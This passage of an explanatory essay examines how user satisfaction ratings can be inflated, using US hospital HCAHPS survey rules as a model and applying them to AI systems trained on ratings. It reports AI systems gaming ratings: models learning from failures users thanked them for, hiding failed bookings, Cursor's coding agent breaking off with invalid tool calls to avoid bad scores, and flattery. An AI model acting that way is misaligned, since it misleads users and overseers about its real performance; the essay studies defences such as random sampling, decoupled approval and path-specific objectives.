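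Polite users caused the most trouble because one version of the judge mistook remarks such as "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" for approval. Three of the five models that relied on it collapsed after their first night of training. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and ignored the reaction if they hadn't. Over two weeks, four of the five models using that judge stayed close to the results of models trained on the true outcomes. Across 97 two-week runs in WebShop, models with a larger share of failed attempts among their training examples tended to perform worse at the end (rank correlation −0.81).

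Kongsilp then tried a customer-service test in which customers could see the conversation but not the company's database. The judge interpreted their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the model. The booking problem had recurred, although this time no model had to learn to hide anything. The customers were satisfied because they didn't know the attempts had failed, so a better reading of their reactions couldn't have revealed the failures.

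Strict filtering has a drawback even when users can see the result. The judge that required a clear verdict accepted few attempts. Most of those were real successes, but the models trained on them slowly got worse, and by day 60 they did no better than models that had judged their own work.

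## Detecting and limiting influence on ratings

American hospitals have much the same incentive as a system trained on ratings, because part of their income depends on what patients report. Their national patient survey, HCAHPS (Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems), prohibits many ways to raise a score without improving the service. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency behind it, introduced the survey nationally in 2006 and began publishing hospitals' scores in 2008. The scores have affected hospital payments since 2012, according to CMS's *Hospital CAHPS (HCAHPS)*.

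### How the hospital survey works

Each month, a hospital or its survey company draws a random sample of adults who stayed at least one night, whatever their insurance. Patients receive the survey between 48 hours and 42 days after they leave, so they don't have to answer in front of hospital staff. According to CMS's *The HCAHPS Survey* (2024), all but the smallest hospitals need at least 300 completed surveys a year, and they must keep sampling after reaching that number so that they can't stop as soon as their average looks good.

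CMS's *HCAHPS Web Survey (English)* (2024) forbids any change to the wording or order of the 32 questions, or to the answer options. Hospitals can add up to 12 questions of their own, but only at the end, where they are least likely to affect the official answers.

Hospitals with CMS approval may run the survey themselves, but hardly any do. CMS's *Introduction to HCAHPS Survey Training* (2026) reports that 18 outside companies handled 99.98% of surveys in the second quarter of 2025. The companies must not tell the staff who cared for a patient how that patient answered, so patients have less reason to fear the consequences of complaining. But the companies have some reason to please the hospitals that hire them.

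CMS then adjusts the scores for the survey method, such as phone or mail, and for differences between hospitals' patients. If people give higher ratings by phone, a hospital shouldn't gain by switching to phone interviews.

These rules stop a hospital from choosing who receives the survey, but patients still choose whether to answer. *Rurality and patients' hospital experience* reports quarterly response rates of 25% to 32% in one US health system. The survey also leaves out people who died in hospital or went on to a hospice or nursing home, probably including many of the sickest patients. CMS says its adjustment also addresses nonresponse bias, but no adjustment can account for unrecorded differences.

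Adjustment can also hide a real difference between hospitals. Among other things, CMS has adjusted for how patients rate their own mental health. A frightening stay could lower that rating, and the adjustment would then partly correct the hospital's score for harm the hospital itself had caused.

### What hospitals may tell patients

Hospitals may tell patients that a survey might arrive and encourage them to complete it, but they must not try to influence the answers. CMS's *HCAHPS DRAFT Quality Assurance Guidelines V19.0* (2024) gives examples of both:

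| Not allowed | Allowed |
|---|---|
| Wearing buttons that say "Always" or "10" | Putting up posters that encourage patients to take part |
| Telling patients that the hospital hopes for a 10 or would be rewarded for one | "What can we do to improve your care?" |
| Asking, before the survey, "On a scale of 0 to 10, how would you rate your hospital stay?" | "Tell us about your stay." |
| A poster saying "Our doctors and nurses always listen carefully to you" | "Let us know if your room is not comfortable." |
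| Offering any incentive to take part | |

The poster is the most interesting example because a hospital might sincerely believe the poster's message. The survey asks how often nurses listened carefully, and the best answer is "Always", so the poster gives patients that answer before they take the survey.

The rules still seem to be in force. CMS's *HCAHPS Quality Assurance Guidelines V19.0 Summary of Changes* (2024), which omits minor rewording, lists no major changes to them between the draft and final versions. The *Addendum to the HCAHPS Quality Assurance Guidelines V19.0* (2026), which applies to patients discharged on or after July 1, 2026, lists no changes to them either.

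### Signs of evasion

A hospital that breaks the rules may have its scores withheld from publication and lose part of its yearly payment increase. There seems to be no public count of violations, so the best evidence of evasion comes from hospitals' own accounts of how they tried to improve their scores.

At Tallahassee Memorial Hospital in Florida, staff asked 41 inpatients the survey's three questions about doctors' communication a day or two after they were admitted. Staff told the doctors which patients had not answered "Always" to all three, and the doctors made an extra effort with those patients. Staff then asked all 41 the same questions on the day they left. Bryant, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Early Admission Surveys on Physicians' Communication Skills*, report that the number who answered "Always" to all three rose from 18 (44%) to 34 (83%).

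Bryant and colleagues present this openly as a way to improve care, and it may have done so. The doctors had been trained in habits such as sitting down, avoiding jargon and asking what questions the patient had. But the guidelines forbid asking patients the survey's questions before the survey arrives. The project is an example of conduct that CMS now forbids, but it doesn't prove that the hospital broke a rule, because it took place in January 2024, a year before this version of the guidelines took effect.

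When staff repeated the questions, the patients may also have realised which answer the hospital wanted. The project had no control group, and Bryant and colleagues do not report whether the hospital's real HCAHPS scores changed. If staff had surveyed a second group twice without passing the first answers to the doctors, the difference between the groups would have shown how much the doctors' extra effort contributed.

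Some hospitals have given staff scripts. LSU Health Sciences Center's *Scripting to Improve HCAHPS Ratings*, a set of training slides, repeatedly capitalizes "ALWAYS" in questions about care. The slides also contain good advice, such as checking whether patients understand their treatment. A line like "This tablet may make you dizzy" gives the patient useful information, while "we always explain your medicines here" mostly supplies an answer for the survey.

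*The Problem With Satisfied Patients* (2015), an *Atlantic* article by Alexandra Robbins reprinted by the Massachusetts Nurses Association, describes hospitals that hired actors to rehearse such scripts with nurses. It also repeats a nurse's account of a hospital that switched to microwaved meals and, when patients gave low scores, told nurses to "make the food sound better". That story comes from a blog, so it shows only what this kind of influence might look like.

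Robbins also examined hospitals that did worse than the national average in at least three categories of medical outcomes. At two-thirds of them, the share of patients who would definitely recommend the hospital was above average. This is a good reason not to choose a surgeon by the recommendation score, but it isn't evidence that the hospitals influenced the answers, because patients can judge a nurse's kindness much more easily than a hospital's complication rate.

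It can be hard to tell whether ratings rose because of influence or better care. *Implementation and Evaluation of the RECAP Framework* (Bruce, Zuniga-Georgy and colleagues, 2026) studied seven Houston hospitals that taught nursing staff to explain what they were doing as they did it. Between 2022 and 2024, scores rose by 2.3 points for communication about medicines and by 3.9 points for cleanliness. Explaining a medicine gives patients something most of them want, but if nurses also drew attention to the cleaning, patients might have given higher cleanliness scores to rooms that were no cleaner.

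Bruce and colleagues did not check whether nurses did this, and had not expected the cleanliness scores to rise. The score for nurse communication, which should have risen most if the course was responsible, rose by only about 1 point, which was not statistically significant. The study had no control group, so a general rise in scores could explain the results just as well.

CMS allows activities meant to improve care or patients' well-being and forbids those intended primarily to influence the survey. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on the hospital's motives, which an inspector can't easily see. A hospital that wants to evade the rule can describe almost any script as a way to improve communication.

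### Allowing for expectations

AI products have no equivalent of these rules. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, reviewed the feedback forms of 32 products and found no official standard for designing them. They say the design of the feedback interface affects users' answers, which developers then use to change the system. Developers therefore have to choose their own safeguards. HCAHPS offers them little help with expectations because it doesn't measure what patients expected or adjust for it.

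The simplest safeguard is to hide which system produced an answer, as Chatbot Arena does until people have voted. But this isn't possible when someone is rating an app they chose themselves. Blind rating also measures something slightly different from satisfaction in ordinary use, since people normally know which model they are using, and its name may affect how carefully they check its work.

When a developer can't hide the system's identity, it can measure expectations alongside the ratings. In the earlier equation, each extra point of expectation changes the rating by c − d, which is assimilation minus the weight of the gap. Suppose c − d is 0.25, and an advertising campaign raises average expectations by 0.8 points while the average rating rises by 0.3 stars. The campaign accounts for 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 stars of that rise, so at most 0.1 stars could come from a better product.

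Because people often know their own tastes, the developer has to estimate c − d with an experiment that assigns expectations at random, as Morabito and colleagues did in their landing-page study. Asking people what they expect can also change the rating they give later, as it did for the supermarket shoppers. To avoid this, the developer could ask one random group of new users what they expect and a different random group for a rating after use. This gives the average expectation and the average rating, but it can't show how any one person's expectation relates to their rating.

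### Checking for a stricter or looser scale

To check for rescaling, researchers can have people rate both themselves and invented cases, called anchoring vignettes, on the same scale, as in some of the happiness research described earlier. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) asked people how much say they had in getting their government to address issues that interested them. Respondents also answered the question for five invented people without clean drinking water. Alison supports a candidate who is likely to win and has promised to fix the problem, while Moses can't vote and suffers in silence.

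Every respondent rates the same vignette character, Moses, so if one group rates him higher than another, the groups are probably using the scale differently. In the original study, self-ratings suggested that citizens had more say in government in China than in Mexico. According to Harvard IQSS's *Anchoring Vignettes (II)*, adjusting for the vignette ratings reversed the order, because the Chinese respondents had lower standards for what counted as having a say.

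The simplest correction replaces a person's rating of their own case with its rank among their ratings of the described cases. Suppose that in January a user gives their AI assistant a 4 and gives a 3 to a described assistant that books the right train on its third attempt. In December they give both a 4. Their own assistant has dropped from above the described one to level with it, and a developer who looked only at its unchanged rating would miss the decline.

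This correction depends on two assumptions. The first is that people use the scale in the same way for themselves and for the invented cases, which King and colleagues call response consistency. This assumption would fail in the online labour market described earlier, where employers gave generous ratings to avoid harming real workers. They would have no reason to protect an invented worker, so correcting with vignettes could leave most of the inflation in place.

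The second assumption, vignette equivalence, is that everyone understands a description as the same level of whatever the question measures, apart from random error. "An assistant that writes good summaries" would violate this assumption, because people may imagine a much better summary as AI systems improve. "An assistant that leaves out one of the report's five conclusions" is safer.

### Testing the prompt

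A company can measure the effect of wording and timing by giving randomly chosen users different prompts and comparing the ratings. With two wordings and two times, it needs four groups, which also show whether a wording matters more at one time than another. The required number of answers per version is roughly

n = 16 × (standard deviation of the ratings / smallest difference worth detecting)²

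which gives an 80% chance of finding a difference of that size at the usual threshold for statistical significance. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 stars, detecting a difference of 0.1 stars takes about 2,300 answers per version, and detecting 0.05 stars takes about 9,200. Small companies may therefore find no effect simply because they have too few users.

Comparing versions of the prompt shows how much the prompt affects ratings, but it can't show which version is right, and all of them might share the same slant. Different versions may also draw responses from different people, so the company has to compare response rates as well as average ratings. Adding deliberate pressure in both directions, as de Quidt and colleagues did, can put bounds on the size of demand effects.

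Companies can also use this kind of experiment to find the most flattering prompt. They routinely test several versions of a page and keep the best performer. If they judge performance by ratings, they will do by hand what the language-learning program in the previous section did automatically. A company that wants a trustworthy score should choose its prompt before seeing the results. It could also keep showing the original prompt to a small random group for years, so that it has one series of ratings unaffected by changes to the prompt.

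### Correcting for who answers

A company can control whom it asks by drawing a random sample of all users, including those who gave up. It can partly correct for who answers by giving more weight to ratings from groups that answer less often. If members of a group answer with probability p, each of their ratings gets a weight of 1/p.

Suppose a company asks 1,000 randomly chosen users for a rating. According to its records, 700 completed their task and 300 did not. Those who completed it would give an average of 4.6 stars and those who did not would give 2.0, so the average over everyone would be 3.82.

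| | Users asked | Share who answer | Answers | Average rating | Weight per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 700 | 30% | 210 | 4.6 | 3.33 |
| Task not completed | 300 | 10% | 30 | 2.0 | 10 |

The unweighted average of the 240 answers is 4.28. With the weights, the 210 answers count for 700 people and the 30 answers for 300, which brings the average back to 3.82.

The correction works here because the people who answered in each group are typical of that group. If the angriest users had left without answering, the 30 remaining answers might average 2.6 instead of 2.0, and the weighted score would be 4.0. That is still too high, but the correction makes it look more trustworthy. When the traits used for the weights don't capture why people don't answer, weighting can even increase the error, as Auerbach believes it did in the survey of federal employees.

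Weighting also makes the result noisier, since in this example 30 people determine 30% of the score. If ratings vary equally in both groups, the weighted average is about as precise as one based on 188 equally weighted answers.

It is usually better to get more answers from the people who didn't respond. A company could pick a small random sample of them and try much harder to reach them, perhaps by phone. HCAHPS requires several attempts to contact each patient, and some versions follow an email with a letter and then a phone call. This costs more per answer, but 50 answers from people who normally wouldn't respond can reveal more about bias than another 5,000 from volunteers.

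### A diagnostic test

After a satisfaction score rises, the company can check whether other measures also improved. If repeat use, task success, complaints and ratings given weeks later all stayed flat, the rise probably came from influence on how users reported their satisfaction. The result of the live test at Meta was even more suspicious, because hearts went up while the helpfulness score fell.

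A report that user retention stayed flat should include a margin of error. Suppose an app's average rating rises from 4.1 to 4.4 stars. In the past, rating increases of that size came with a rise of about 3 percentage points in the share of users who returned within a month. If that share now changes by 0 points, give or take 1, the higher rating may not reflect a better experience. If the margin is 5 points, the company learns very little, because the usual 3-point rise could still have happened.

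Each of these measures can also mislead:

| Measure | Why it might stay flat despite a real improvement | Why it might improve without one |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat use | People already have to use the product for work | Flattery brings them back |
| Task success | The improvement was in speed or tone | The system records failures as successes |
| Complaints | More people learned how to complain | The company made complaining harder |
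| Ratings weeks later | People have adapted or become stricter | Unhappy users have left |

The test is most convincing when the measures come from different sources and the company also knows of a change that could explain the rise, such as a new prompt. If the score jumped on the day the prompt changed and the other measures didn't change, the new prompt probably caused the rise. Task success is especially useful when someone outside the system checks it. In the simulated booking task, checking the airline's records would have shown that the satisfied customers had no tickets.

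A company that pays bonuses for all four measures gives its staff a reason to influence those as well. It is safer to keep at least one measure out of anyone's targets and check it only on a random sample.

### Removing the incentive in training

A developer who trains an AI system on ratings can try to stop the training from rewarding influence over them. The easiest step is to give the system no control over when or how people rate it, much as a hospital hands its survey to an outside company. Ordinary app code would pick conversations at random and show a fixed form, and the system would have no information about which ones were picked. Tasks that fail or end early should stay in the sample, so that the system can't avoid a bad score by breaking off, as Cursor's coding agent did by making invalid tool calls.

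Asking for ratings at random times takes little effort, though it means giving up some convenient moments to ask. Cursor's experience suggests that closing a gap in what gets scored can work. But the system still interacts with the user before the form appears, so random timing doesn't stop it from flattering them, lowering their expectations or hiding a mistake.

#### Decoupled approval

Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a more ambitious method in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). At each step, the system draws two actions independently from the options it would normally choose between. It carries out one and receives feedback on the other. If the action it carries out makes the rater more generous, that action doesn't get credit for the higher rating.

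Suppose a voice assistant answers a question directly half of the time and plays a cheerful tune first the other half. When people only read a description of each version, they rate the direct answer 4.0 and the one with the tune 3.5, because the tune wastes their time. But hearing the tune puts them in a good mood, which adds a star to whatever they rate next.

| Action being rated | Ordinary feedback | Decoupled feedback |
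|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Play the tune first | 4.5 | 4.0 |

With ordinary feedback, the tune gets the higher rating because people rate it while enjoying its effect. With decoupled feedback, half of the people rating either action have just heard the tune, so each action gains half a star on average. This gain cancels out when the two are compared, and training favours the direct answer.

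Decoupling works only if the influence raises the ratings of all actions equally. If a user has to read a flattering reply to rate it, the flattery can still sway them, even if the system actually gave a different reply. Decoupling therefore protects better against changes the system makes to the user's mood or the rating form than against influence from the text the user is judging.

The method also requires people to judge actions whose results they never experience. A user can say whether an assistant should report a failed booking, but not how much they would have enjoyed a hotel they never visited. Someone has to describe the action accurately, and if the system writes the description, it can hide the failure. Training is also slower because the feedback on one action contains noise from another.

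Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent could interfere with the objects that carried its feedback. Agents trained with standard methods learned to interfere, while those trained with decoupled approval learned the intended task. This is good evidence that the mathematics can work in practice, but an agent moving objects is very different from a chatbot influencing a person.

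#### Path-specific objectives

Another approach is to reward the system only for raising the rating in acceptable ways. An assistant can raise the rating by improving the service, or by changing the user's expectations, mood or standards. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt use a diagram of causes and effects, on which designers mark the user's judgement as something the system should not use to raise the rating. The designers then train the system on the effect its action would have had if that judgement had been the same as under a default action.

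The expectation equation can show the difference. If an action changes quality by Δq and expectation by Δe, the rating changes by

(b + d)Δq + (c − d)Δe

Ordinary training rewards the whole sum, while a path-specific objective rewards only the first term. Suppose b + d is 0.8 and c − d is −0.2. A gloomy introduction that lowers expectations by 1 point raises the rating by 0.2, while improving the answer's quality by 0.2 points raises it by 0.16. Ordinary training therefore favours the gloomy introduction, whereas the path-specific objective gives it no reward and still gives the better answer 0.16.

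Nobody can observe the rating a user would have given for the same service if their expectations had not changed, so the developer has to estimate it from a model of the user. If the model is wrong, training may reward influence that the model does not account for. The objective also removes only the reward for influence, so the system may still change users' expectations by accident.

Blocking every effect through the user's expectations can also remove the reward for useful behaviour. An honest warning that a train connection is tight changes what a traveller expects and helps them plan. The assistant would get no credit for that help unless the developer's causal diagram included it as a separate benefit.

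Farquhar and colleagues' work is mainly theoretical. There seems to be no published test of either method on satisfaction ratings from real users of an AI product, so random sampling and a fixed form are more practical for now.

### If no wording is neutral

Every question has some wording, and almost everyone expects something. A user who reads no product description still has an expectation, and a form with equal numbers of good and bad options is still only one possible form. This casts doubt on the idea, which these remedies might seem to assume, that people have a true rating which influence then distorts.

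In *Life Satisfaction, Ethical Reflection, and the Science of Happiness* (2007), the philosopher Daniel Haybron gives a deeper version of this objection for ratings of whole lives. He argues that two people with equally good lives can reasonably rate them differently, without either being mistaken about her life. One values gratitude and is satisfied with what she has, while the other values ambition and thinks being satisfied would mean settling for too little. The standard each chooses reflects her ethical values and perspective, and the facts of a life usually allow more than one reasonable choice.

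If Haybron is right, better survey methods can't find a single correct level of satisfaction. They can still make scores comparable by collecting them under the same conditions, so that differences are more likely to come from the service. CMS needs comparable scores to pay hospitals fairly, but it doesn't need a neutral question to get them. A nurse's "10" button distorts the comparison because nurses at other hospitals don't wear one. If every nurse wore one, the comparison might be fair again, but it would be less informative because so many patients would answer 10.

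Haybron's argument is still a problem when the groups being compared have different standards. Differences between individual patients mostly average out in a large sample, but patients at a famous hospital may all expect more than patients elsewhere. A comparison also depends on which answers the agency counts. Suppose 80% of patients at hospital A answer "Always", 5% "Usually" and 15% "Sometimes", while the figures at hospital B are 70%, 25% and 5%. With these same honest answers, hospital A ranks higher if only "Always" counts, as in the main published scores, but B ranks higher if "Usually" counts too.

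A comparable score can also be a poor measure of what patients need. Robbins cites a national study by Joshua Fenton in which the patients most satisfied with their doctors were more likely to die in the next four years. Fenton suggests that doctors who want high ratings may avoid raising unwelcome subjects such as smoking. Bryant and colleagues cite other research linking good HCAHPS scores with lower mortality, so the relationship probably depends on which patients and questions researchers study.

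The arbitrariness Haybron describes is much smaller for narrow questions. A grateful traveller and a demanding one may disagree about whether a booking assistant was satisfactory, but they should agree about whether it booked the train they asked for. A developer who wants to know whether people got what they wanted can ask them directly, check their answers against the booking records, and reserve the satisfaction score for comparing versions under the same conditions.
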